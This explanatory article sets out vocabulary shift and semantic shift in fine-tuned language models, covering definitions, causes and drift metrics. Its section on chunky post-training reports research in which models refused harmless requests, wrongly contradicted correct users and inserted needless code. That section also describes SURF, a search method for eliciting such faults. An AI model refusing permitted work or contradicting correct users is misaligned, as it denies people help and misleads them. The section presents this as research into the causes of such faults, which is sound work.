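# Vocabulary shift and semantic shift in fine-tuned language models

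## What are vocabulary shift and semantic shift?

Vocabulary shift and semantic shift are two ways in which the texts a language model is used on can differ from the texts it was trained on. A vocabulary shift changes the words but not how the ideas behind them are connected, while a semantic shift changes those connections and keeps the words. For example, a model that classifies restaurant reviews as praise or complaint undergoes a vocabulary shift when reviewers from another country start using the site and bring different slang. A semantic shift occurs when restaurants that people used to praise for their food lose their cooks and hire better waiters, so that reviews mentioning food are now mostly complaints. Both shifts can happen at once, and a drop in accuracy alone does not show which one caused it.

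### Why a held-out score is not enough

To build a language model, developers first train a large neural network on an enormous and varied body of text and then adapt it to more particular uses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence for text, image and video models. Fine-tuning is one way to adapt the model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or behaviour. In the simplest case, each example is a text with a label, such as "praise" or "complaint", which is the answer the model should give. The label can also be a whole sentence, such as the French translation of the text in one of the running examples in Michel's *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

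The examples come from a source that produces some pairs of text and label often and others almost never. These probabilities make up the data distribution. Nobody can write down this distribution for restaurant reviews, but the mathematics of training depends on it. Michel explains that training lowers the average error over a finite sample in the hope of lowering it over the whole distribution, and that the usual guarantees cover only new examples from that same distribution. In the standard check, called a held-out test, developers set some examples aside, train the model on the rest and count its errors on the held-out examples. This test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a quirk of the source, because the held-out examples have the same quirk.

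A fine-tuned model can score far worse on other kinds of text than on held-out examples from its own collection. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, to tell machine-written text from human-written text. On held-out examples from its own collection of academic peer reviews, the detector reached an AUROC of 1.000, which means it almost always ranked a machine-written text above a human-written one. On a collection of ten mixed kinds of text, it reached 0.533, where random guessing gives 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it caught 99.9% of the machine-written texts in the first collection and 3.4% in the second. A detector trained on the mixed collection and tested on the peer reviews reached 0.931, so the held-out score didn't even predict how large the loss would be.

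Those two collections differ in nearly everything, including genre, topics, phrasing, and the models that wrote the machine half. Shen and colleagues reduced these differences by training on nine of the ten kinds of text and testing on the tenth, with the same generating models throughout. The loss was smaller but still substantial, and the detector often classified human writing on unfamiliar topics as machine-made with near certainty. Even so, a new topic brings new words and may also change which features are associated with machine authorship, and the score doesn't separate these two effects.

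The same difficulty appears in the wider literature. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on how language models generalise. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other studies kept finding models that failed on a new genre or topic, or that relied on rules of thumb that held only in their training data. A new genre brings new words, among other changes, whereas a rule of thumb fails when two features that occurred together in training no longer do. Telling these problems apart requires some account of how a text is produced.

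### Two factors

Write *x* for a text, *y* for its label and *c* for the concepts that the text expresses. A concept is a property of what a text says, such as its topic, its sentiment or who is speaking, that many different words can express. Suppose that the label depends on the text only through the concepts: once a reader knows that a review praises the food, the choice between "delicious" and "scrumptious" makes no further difference to the label. Then the joint probability splits in two:

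P(x, c, y) = P(c, y) · P(x | c)

One can read this as a two-step process. The first step is to choose a set of concepts and a label according to how often they occur together, P(c, y), and the second is to choose words for those concepts, P(x | c). Vocabulary shift changes only P(x | c), while semantic shift changes only P(c, y).

Earlier work on images also used this split. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) wrote the distribution of pictures as the probability of a set of attributes, such as shape, colour and the label, times the probability of a picture given those attributes. They assumed that only the first factor changes. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses a similar but more restrictive model, in which one attribute always matches the label, the others may only correlate with it, and a shift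 is a change in the proportions of the subgroups. Assuming that only the first factor changes may do little harm for coloured shapes, since a red heart looks much the same in any collection. For text, this assumption leaves out half of the problem, because the second factor covers the endlessly many ways people can say the same thing.

### The review example

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews, half of which are positive and half negative. Food is the topic of 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, and the rest are about service. Topic therefore predicts the label, since 90% of the food reviews are positive. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the fine-tuning data but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut, or in many papers a spurious correlation.

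One of the food reviews might read "The soup was delicious, and I would order it again." A vocabulary shift turns it into something like "Proper scrummy broth, that, I'd have another bowl." The review still praises food, and food still makes up 90% of the praise. A semantic shift leaves the original sentence unchanged but makes reviews like it rare. Most reviews are now like "The soup was cold and the bread was stale" or "The waiter was friendly and quick". Each of these two types already made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and each makes up 45% after the topic proportions reverse.

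| | Fine-tuning data | After vocabulary shift | After semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, about food | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Praise, about service | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Complaint, about food | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Complaint, about service | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Share of praise among food reviews | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Wording | old | new | old |

The reversal is an unusually clean case because it changes only which sentiment goes with which topic. Half of the reviews still praise and half are still about food, so neither praise nor food has become more common. If reviewers use different words for topic and sentiment, the frequency of every word also stays the same.

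Real experiments come reasonably close to both columns. *When Distributions Shifts* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to rewrite tweets, with instructions to keep the sentiment and meaning but vary the words and grammar. If the model followed those instructions, this is about as close to a pure vocabulary shift as anyone is likely to get. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) gives an example that closely parallels the reversal, in which Amazon reviews tend to be positive in the training data and that link reverses at test time.

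### Covariate, label and concept shift

Most papers on the subject still use terms for changes in data that statisticians had before language models were fine-tuned. These terms describe only texts and labels, with no concepts in between. In covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the right label for any given text stays the same, so P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of texts within each label stays the same, so P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. In concept shift, the same texts get different labels, so P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. These definitions are from Michel, but usage varies, and Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the change in P(y | x) that Michel calls concept shift.

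It is tempting to match vocabulary shift with covariate shift and semantic shift with concept shift. This does not work, and one line of algebra shows why. If the label depends on the text only through the concepts, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) · P(c | x), with the sum over all c.

The right label for a text depends on which concepts the text expresses and which label goes with those concepts. Suppose for now that every text shows its concepts plainly. When the topic proportions reverse, "The soup was cold" still deserves the label "complaint", so P(y | x) has not changed. The semantic shift in the review example is therefore a covariate shift, and so is the rewording. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies new domains, broken shortcuts and deliberately perturbed texts all as covariate shift. This classification is correct,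 but it does not distinguish vocabulary shift from semantic shift.

| What changes | Factor that moves | Nearest standard name |
|---|---|---|
| New words for the same concepts | words given concepts | covariate shift |
| Old words take on other meanings | words given concepts | concept shift |
| A shortcut concept changes its company | concepts, with the labelling rule kept | covariate shift, if texts show their concepts plainly |
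| A different label becomes right for the same concepts | label given concepts | concept shift |
| One label becomes more common | label, with its usual concepts kept | label shift |

The proviso about plain texts matters because, for vague texts, P(y | x) can change even when P(y | c) does not. "We had the soup" reveals the topic but not the sentiment. If happy and unhappy diners are equally likely to write it about their food, praise is the better guess by nine to one in the fine-tuning data, and complaint is the better guess by nine to one after the reversal. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) extends this point to the model's numerical representation of a text, which almost inevitably loses information. A review can therefore be plain to a human reader but vague in the form the model classifies. Covariate shift may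 then hold for the texts but fail for the representations, in which case a correction that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new texts will go wrong without warning. The paper also considers variables outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Where the label depends on these as well as on the text's concepts, the two-factor model is only an approximation.

P(c, y) can be factored further into P(c) · P(y | c), where P(c) describes how the concepts combine and P(y | c) describes which label goes with them. In the review example, only P(c) changed, but the labelling rule can change too. Suppose the site decides that "praise" now means praise of the food and that everything else counts as a complaint. A glowing review of a waiter then gets a new label. The old rule is now wrong, and a model couldn't learn this from the reviews alone, however well it understood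 the language.

Suppose two sites have the same fine-tuning data and the same new reviews, but one has since swapped its two labels. A model receives identical input from both sites and gives identical answers, so whatever it gets right on one it gets wrong on the other, and its two accuracies add up to 100%. Michel uses swapped labels in this way to show that "distribution shift" in the broadest sense is too broad to be useful. Hupkes and colleagues similarly observe that if the same example has contradictory labels in training and in testing, it is unclear what would count as generalising well. Researchers usually respond by fine-tuning again or by adding a marker of the task or domain to the input, both of which give the model new information.

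A shortcut based on topic is different when the topic starts to appear with a different sentiment, because the fine-tuning data already contain evidence against the shortcut in the one review in ten where topic and sentiment don't match. If all the praise and none of the complaints were about food, a rule based on topic and a rule based on sentiment would fit those data equally well. The labels would then not favour the right rule, though something the model learned before fine-tuning might.

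### Boundary cases

A word can change its meaning while keeping its form. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) mentions "nice", which moved from "foolish" to "pleasant", and "boor", which once meant a peasant. If reviewers start writing that the tacos were "sick", meaning very good, the relationship between concepts and label stays the same, and only the mapping from word to concept changes. That mapping belongs to P(x | c), so strictly by the definition this is a vocabulary shift. Its effect differs from that of an unknown word, which gives a model little information. A familiar word in a new sense misleads the model, because the correct label for the identical text has changed.

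Hupkes and colleagues use the phrase "it doesn't run" as an example of a changed P(y | x), but it seems to be a case of semantic shift. The phrase is a complaint in a software review and a compliment in a mascara review because "run" has a different meaning in each. The rule that links concepts to labels is the same for both products: failing to work is bad and staying in place is good.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models small programs together with written rules for running them. In one condition, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" subtracts. In another, they replaced the operators with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings came only from the rules. Across eleven frontier models, accuracy in predicting a program's final state reached 90% at best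 under the ordinary rules, and it fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points as the rules changed and the programs grew more complex. The paper calls both conditions semantic shift, but they count as vocabulary shift here because they change how symbols express operations, not how the operations combine. The prompt included the new meanings, so missing information does not explain the drop in accuracy.

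A concept can also become more common while its association with other concepts stays the same. Suppose complaints rise to 80% of all reviews, while food remains the topic in 90% of the praise and 10% of the complaints. This is label shift. P(c, y) has changed, so by the equation alone it would count as semantic shift, but the association between topic and sentiment has not changed. (The odds ratio, a common measure of association between two yes-or-no features, is 81 in both cases.) The shortcut still becomes less reliable, as the share of praise among food reviews falls from 90% to 69%. It seems best to treat label shift as separate from both vocabulary shift and semantic shift, and Wiles and colleagues separate it from spurious correlation in their own scheme.

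A real dataset may contain both shortcuts and rare attributes. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes shortcuts from rare attributes, rare labels and attributes absent from training, and identifies which of these are present in twelve datasets. It lists MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, under rare attributes but not under shortcuts. Hupkes and colleagues, however, name MultiNLI as particularly prone to shortcuts. Michel explains that shortcuts arise in this kind of data because the people asked to write contradictions often used words like "not" and "never". Both descriptions can be true if negation is rare overall but common among the contradictions. A fall in accuracy on such a dataset may therefore be partly due to rarity as well as to a broken correlation.

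The hardest case is when the choice of words itself carries meaning. Michel discusses "queer" and other terms that some speakers use as insults and that members of the groups concerned have reclaimed. Even human annotators can find it difficult to judge whether a sentence with such a word is toxic without knowing who is speaking. Replacing the word with a neutral synonym removes a hint about the speaker, and the label partly depends on that hint. Milder cases are common. For example, "scrummy" suggests a British writer, so if British reviewers complain more, the word is evidence about the label.

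One can repair the model by adding the speaker to the list of concepts, much as Wiles and colleagues count the hospital that took a mammogram among the attributes of the image. Once dialect is a concept, however, a wave of reviews in a new dialect is a change in how common a concept is, and no longer a vocabulary shift. How a change is classified therefore depends on a list of concepts chosen beforehand. The distinction is still useful, but a claim about either shift is incomplete without the list. A reasonable rule is to include every property that is relevant to the label or correlates with it in the fine-tuning data, and to count the rest as wording.

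### Other uses of the names

Neither term is standard, and "semantic shift" has many other meanings. Linguists use it for change in a word's meaning over time, as does the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018). The survey also covers what it calls cultural shifts, changes in what people associate with a word, which are much closer to changes in which concepts appear together. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) applies the linguists' sense to differences between two datasets. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) uses the term for how meaning changes within a single long text.

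Some machine learning papers use "semantic shift" in almost the opposite sense to the one defined above. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a change in P(y | x), including the arrival of classes that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Under that definition, the reversed reviews are not a semantic shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses the term for a change in the features that distinguish the labels, as opposed to background features. Li and colleagues adopt those terms and count a misspelling of "wonderful" as a semantic shift, since the word signals the sentiment. Under the two-factor model, the misspelling is a vocabulary shift because it changes the spelling but not the sentiment. The closest terms to vocabulary shift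 and semantic shift as defined here are probably the "diversity shift" and "correlation shift" of *OoD-Bench* (2021).

"Vocabulary" can also mean the fixed list of tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model uses to handle text. Engineers can lengthen this list. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, reports that a longer list spreads the model's probabilities over more options and raises its prediction error on the same text. Lengthening the list changes the model, whereas a vocabulary shift is a change in what people write and can affect a model whose token list has stayed the same.

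## Why does each kind of shift arise in practice?

Vocabulary shift usually arises because different people, or the same people some years later, express familiar ideas in other words. Semantic shift can arise from changes in the world, as when restaurants that reviewers praised lose their cooks. In most of the cases that researchers have traced, though, the connection the model learned came from how someone selected, wrote or combined the fine-tuning examples, and it disappears in texts from any other source.

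### Causes of vocabulary shift

Every profession has its own words and gives some common words special meanings. For a philosopher, an accident is a property that a thing has but doesn't need, so a model fine-tuned on news reports may misinterpret an essay about accidents even though the word is in its vocabulary. A new medium can have the same effect even when the subject stays the same. Translation systems in the late 2010s were trained mainly on news and parliamentary proceedings, and Michel tested such systems on Reddit comments full of slang and misspellings. In one comment he made up as an illustration, "actually" is spelled "actualy" and "to be honest" is shortened to "tbh". In May 2018, Google Translate's French version replaced "tbh" with "hb" and "actualy" with the French for "in the process of".

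Dialect can cause worse errors than slang when the misreading looks like ordinary language. Michel cites a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them" because of a difference in dialect. Historical documents also differ in spelling. Before spelling was standardised, a writer could use "onely" and "only" in the same text, so even the most common words may appear in forms that are missing from a model's fine-tuning data.

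The prompts people send to chatbots change over time and as new users join. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures the size of these changes in WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The paper compares earlier prompts with later ones, prompts from different groups of users (defined by when they joined and how much they wrote), and prompts from nine places, including Tokyo, Paris and California. One of its measures, BLEU, reflects how many words and short phrases two sets of texts share. Another, MAUVE, compares a model's numerical representations of the two sets and is close to 1 when they are alike.

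They then fine-tuned pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one model on the old kind of prompt and the other on data from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model in each pair answered better.

| Prompts compared | BLEU | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.57 | 0.96 | | |
| Different user groups | 0.49 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Earlier and later | 0.24 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
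| Different places | 0.16 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's main figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. Over time the wording changed a good deal, but the model trained on older prompts lost only somewhat more often than it won. That comparison is milder than the others because the other model also trained on prompts from the earlier months. Between user groups, the wording overlapped almost as much as in random samples, yet the model trained on the wrong group's prompts lost nearly every time. New words are unlikely to explain most of that loss. When Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts, they found that heavy users often sent variations of one template, whereas light users asked about a wider range of things. People can differ in this way in what they want from the model and how they structure their requests while using much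 the same vocabulary.

Names can also change while the things they refer to stay the same. When Twitter became X in 2023, people could keep making the same complaints about it under a new name. Computer programs are a clearer example, because a programmer can rename a variable throughout a program without affecting what the program does. Poorly named code is common, and a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a finished program, often has no access to the original names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced names first with similar words, then with placeholders such as "var0", and finally with names from an unrelated program. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, generally became less accurate at interpreting the code with each step. With misleading names, their answers often shifted towards what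 the names suggested.

Part of the reason may be that models memorize programs. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models sometimes reproduced a program's old output when the correct output was a new one. This error became much rarer, and often vanished, once the original names were gone. The familiar names had apparently cued the models to recall the program.

### Causes of semantic shift

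Selection can connect two concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that topic and sentiment are unrelated on a restaurant site, so that praise of food, praise of service, complaints about food and complaints about service each make up 25% of the reviews. A developer keeps 90% of the praise of food and of the complaints about service, but only 10% of the rest. The result is the 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the earlier review example. More generally, if a text with concepts *c* and label *y* has the probability *s*(*c*, *y*) of entering the collection, then

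P_collected(c, y) = s(c, y) · P(c, y) / Z,

where Z is the overall share of texts kept. As long as the selection ignores wording, P(x | c) stays the same. A model fine-tuned on this collection therefore meets a pure semantic shift when it returns to the full site.

Researchers sometimes select data this way on purpose. For one experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) kept only restaurant reviews that either mentioned ambiance and were positive or did not mention it and were negative. This left 4,038 training examples, and the paper tested on 4,279 counterexamples. This is an extreme case because no training example contradicts the shortcut. A developer could get a similar result by accident, for instance by taking praise from a travel site and complaints from a customer-service inbox, since every difference between the two sources would then predict the label.

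The people who write the examples also have habits. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from 2015, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the same instructions to three language models from 2023. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess the label from the new sentence alone. BERT was right on 72% of the human sentences and between 86% and 96% of the machine-written ones, compared with the third it would get right by guessing at random.

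In the human-written SNLI data, 93% of the sentences with "Nobody" are contradictions, since denying that anyone is there is an easy way to write something false. GPT-4 instead changed the setting. Given a sentence about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that they were in a swimming pool. "Swimming" appears more than 16,000 times in the training sentences GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions. In this respect, the language models were more predictable annotators than the crowd workers, which matters now that developers use models to write so much training data. The crowd workers' habits still affect current work because researchers still train on SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a classifier given only the second sentence of each pair was most confident about contradictions, where it relied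 on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Such habits may be avoidable. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a similar collection about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models with 27 billion parameters scored only 21% to 29% without the first sentence, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem because they are F1 scores, which drop when a model gives the same answer every time. A model that always answered "neutral" because the first sentence was missing would score about 17% on three equally common labels, whether or not the remaining sentences contained give-away words.

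Identity terms can become linked to toxicity even when annotators have no unusual labeling habits, because insults aimed at a minority often name that minority. In a collection of online comments, the name may then predict the label "toxic". The link weakens or reverses on a forum where members of the group talk about their own lives, and a filter that relies on it will remove harmless comments there. Annotators who don't know who is speaking can strengthen the link by mistaking a reclaimed word for an insult. Michel warns that mismatches between training data and the world can further disadvantage minority groups.

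Even a sentence pattern can become tied to a subject. FlanV2, a collection of instructions for fine-tuning, puts the examples for each task into a fixed set of templates. Under the rule that anything correlated with the label is a concept, the pattern then counts as a concept and not as wording. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the link strong. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements of fact and gave each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, its own sequence of parts of speech. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts in the usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. They still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time when antonyms changed a sentence's meaning but left it in the usual pattern.

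Shaib and colleagues also found drops on FlanV2 tasks in finished models, including GPT-4o, but that test is less convincing. They counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, so harder templates end up in the unfamiliar group, where scores would fall even without a learned link. It is also unknown whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2.

### Chunky post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, and fine-tuning on example conversations is a large part of it. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that each dataset, or chunk, also teaches whatever else its examples have in common. The people who compile a dataset often choose its style without noticing. If the requests in a coding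 dataset are unusually formal, for example, the model may learn to treat formal wording as a request for code.

In the two-factor model, the style of the request is a concept and the kind of answer is the label. The shift occurs when people write formally about something other than code. Unlike the restaurant reviews, which each have a correct label, the examples in a coding dataset show that code is sometimes the right answer but rarely show when it isn't.

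To find misplaced behaviour, Murray and colleagues built a search program, SURF, that needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. The user describes a fault, such as contradicting people who are right. SURF starts from a long list of features that a prompt can have, for example "The query is in Russian", and then repeats these steps:

1. It draws up to five features at random and has a language model write a prompt with all of them. It typically does this 360 times per round.
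2. It sends the prompts to the model under test, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight, the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have the feature.
4. It draws features for the next round in proportion to these weights.

The search thus moves towards combinations of features that produce the fault. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel for up to 20 rounds. They tested leading commercial models of late 2025 and Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For each model and fault, the table gives the share of the 75 final prompts that produced the fault.

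| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
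| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

SURF looks for the worst prompts it can find, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A low figure may also mean that the search missed failures a better one would have found. But the faults recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only a little lower than for the original wording.

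Some faults, however, depended on tiny differences in wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct sum. It rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials and "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none. Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which phrasings triggered the denial.

Finding the cause of a fault requires the training data, which the makers of commercial models do not publish. For Tülu 3, all of the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples are public, and a program named TURF searches them. First, a language model describes ten features of every request and ten of every answer, and TURF sorts the request features into 25,000 groups of similar ones. Given a faulty answer, TURF picks the feature most responsible for the fault, finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data, and counts how often each group of request features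 appears with them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the original request whose group has the highest count.

The suspected trigger for needless code was highly formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. A small set of examples can be enough to cause a shift. In Tülu 3, 220 examples that teach the model who made it also led it to sometimes claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models.

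To test whether a correlation in the data caused a fault, Murray and colleagues added suspected triggers to other prompts. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the problems contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. The answers in that dataset use sympy, a Python tool that Tülu 3 has no access to, 65% of the time. When the researchers put LaTeX into other problems without changing the mathematics, the use of sympy rose by 50% and accuracy fell, because the model made up the tool's output and often got it wrong. They also reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match some data-extraction exercises, with headings like "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its score dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

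The most direct evidence comes from retraining. About 250 examples teach Tülu 3 to reject questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After this training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions and proper answers. Both changes reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing a larger dataset, about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users, also reduced the false denials, so separate datasets can reinforce each other's effects.

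Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned links and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The links also appeared in the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. The causal evidence is limited to Tülu 3 and to single exchanges. The commercial models plausibly fail for the same reason, since their faults look so similar, but this is an inference. The paper relates its findings to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

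### Why the two usually arrive together

A new source of text usually changes both the words and the connections between ideas. One of the early WildChat prompts that Seegmiller and Preum give as examples asks for sentences with the word "impartial". A later one tells the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney and to follow a required structure. It has new vocabulary and also combines strict formatting with a creative task. The example from Paris asks for help with software documentation and is in French, although they meant to keep only English prompts, so the place, language and task all change together.

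Moving to another source changes both P(x | c) and P(c, y), because people in another profession or country use different words and have different concerns. When a model for restaurant reviews moves to software reviews, it sees "responsive" as praise instead of "delicious". Mentions of service may also stop going with complaints if the software company has a good support team. Keeping one factor fixed takes deliberate work, such as rewriting texts without changing their meaning or filtering them without regard to wording.

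A single accuracy figure cannot separate the two effects. Suppose the restaurant model is right about 95% of the reviews that fit the old link (praise of food and complaints about service) and about 45% of those that don't. The fine-tuning data contain 90% fitting reviews, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. On a new site, it scores 70%. At least three explanations give exactly this number:

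| | Share of fitting reviews | Accuracy on fitting reviews | Accuracy on the others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 90% | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| New words only | 90% | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| New connections only | 50% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Some of both | 70% | 85% | 35% | 70% |

If *s* is the share of fitting reviews, *v* is the accuracy lost to unfamiliar words, and this loss is assumed to be the same for both kinds of review, then the overall accuracy is 0.45 + 0.5*s* − *v*. This equation has two unknowns, but someone can estimate *s* by counting the fitting reviews in a sample of the new ones, and then solve for *v*. The assumption of an equal loss may be wrong, however. A model that cannot tell the sentiment of the new words may fall back on the topic, in which case the new vocabulary lowers accuracy most on the reviews that break the old link between topic and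 sentiment.

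## How can each shift be measured between two datasets?

Developers can measure vocabulary shift by comparing word frequencies in the old and new texts, and semantic shift by comparing which concepts and labels occur together. The first comparison needs only the texts, but the second needs annotated examples from both datasets. Many text metrics use no annotations. They respond to new wording but can stay the same when the correlation between a concept and a label reverses. Word frequencies also change when people write more about one topic and less about another, so even a clear rise in such a metric may not reflect a change in wording.

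### Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift

In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues divide the difference between a text and a fine-tuning dataset into three kinds of drift. Vocabulary drift depends on the text's content words, which are mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For a text with *n* content words *w*, it is

−(1/*n*) Σ log P_train(*w*),

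where P_train(*w*) is the frequency of *w* among all content words in the fine-tuning data. A text full of words that are rare there gets a high value. The formula gives the log-perplexity, or average surprise, of a unigram model, a very simple language model that predicts each word from its overall frequency and ignores the words around it.

Structural drift applies the same idea to grammar. Software first replaces each of the text's *m* words by its part of speech, and a second simple model predicts each of these tags from the four before it:

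−(1/*m*) Σ log P_train(tag_i | tag_i−4, …, tag_i−1).

(The paper prints both formulas without the minus sign but describes them as cross-entropies, which have one.)

Semantic drift compares the uses of the same word in the text *x* and in the fine-tuning data D:

(1/*n*) Σ d(*w*; *x*, D).

Here *d* is the average cosine distance between RoBERTa's numerical representations of *w* in the fine-tuning data and in the new text. RoBERTa represents a word differently in different contexts, so the distance should be large if "sick" means ill in the fine-tuning data and excellent in the new text. The representations come from RoBERTa before any fine-tuning.

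Under the two-factor model, a change in a word's meaning is vocabulary shift, so this "semantic drift" does not measure semantic shift, although semantic shift may still affect it a little. For example, if "soup" used to appear near compliments and now appears near complaints, its context has changed and its representation probably has too.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the metrics predict a model's errors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on Amazon reviews from each of 43 product categories, on Amazon reviews from each year between 2001 and 2015, and on each of the five training genres of MultiNLI. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a correct prediction from an example's drift, using only held-out examples from the model's own category, year or genre. They then averaged these probabilities over examples from other categories, years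 or genres to predict the model's accuracy there.

Accuracy changed very little. The average change was −1.04 percentage points between product categories, −0.20 between years and −1.83 between MultiNLI genres, and in many cases accuracy rose. A forecast of no change is therefore hard to improve on. The table gives each prediction's root mean square error as a percentage of that forecast's error.

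| Prediction based on | Product categories | Years | MultiNLI genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary drift | 51.8% | 105.8% | 81.5% |
| Structural drift | 91.4% | 146.1% | 80.6% |
| Semantic drift | 58.4% | 110.4% | 79.1% |
| All three | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Distance in the fine-tuned model | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |

The three metrics together beat the no-change forecast on every dataset, but the gains are small in absolute terms. The paper's means and standard deviations imply that the no-change forecast was off by about 1.5 points for categories, 0.6 for years and 3.4 for genres. The combined metrics reduced these errors to roughly 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points. The shifts were too mild to show how well the metrics would predict a large loss.

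The last row of the table uses the distance between a new text and the fine-tuning texts in the fine-tuned model's own representations. This distance predicted accuracy badly but was by far the best at ranking single examples. For new product categories, it had an 82% chance of ranking an example the model got right above one it got wrong, compared with 60% for the three drift metrics together. It may therefore be useful for choosing which texts a person should check, but it may not give a good estimate of how many the model will get wrong.

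The correlations between the three drift metrics range from 0.10 to 0.50, so the metrics overlap but are far from interchangeable. Chang and colleagues measure changes in P(x) and leave P(y | x) to future work. None of the metrics uses the labels, so if a review site swapped its two labels, every drift value would stay the same.

### Word counts depend on what people write about

Swapping labels is an extreme case of semantic shift because the texts stay the same. In a semantic shift the texts usually change too, so a vocabulary metric can also react.

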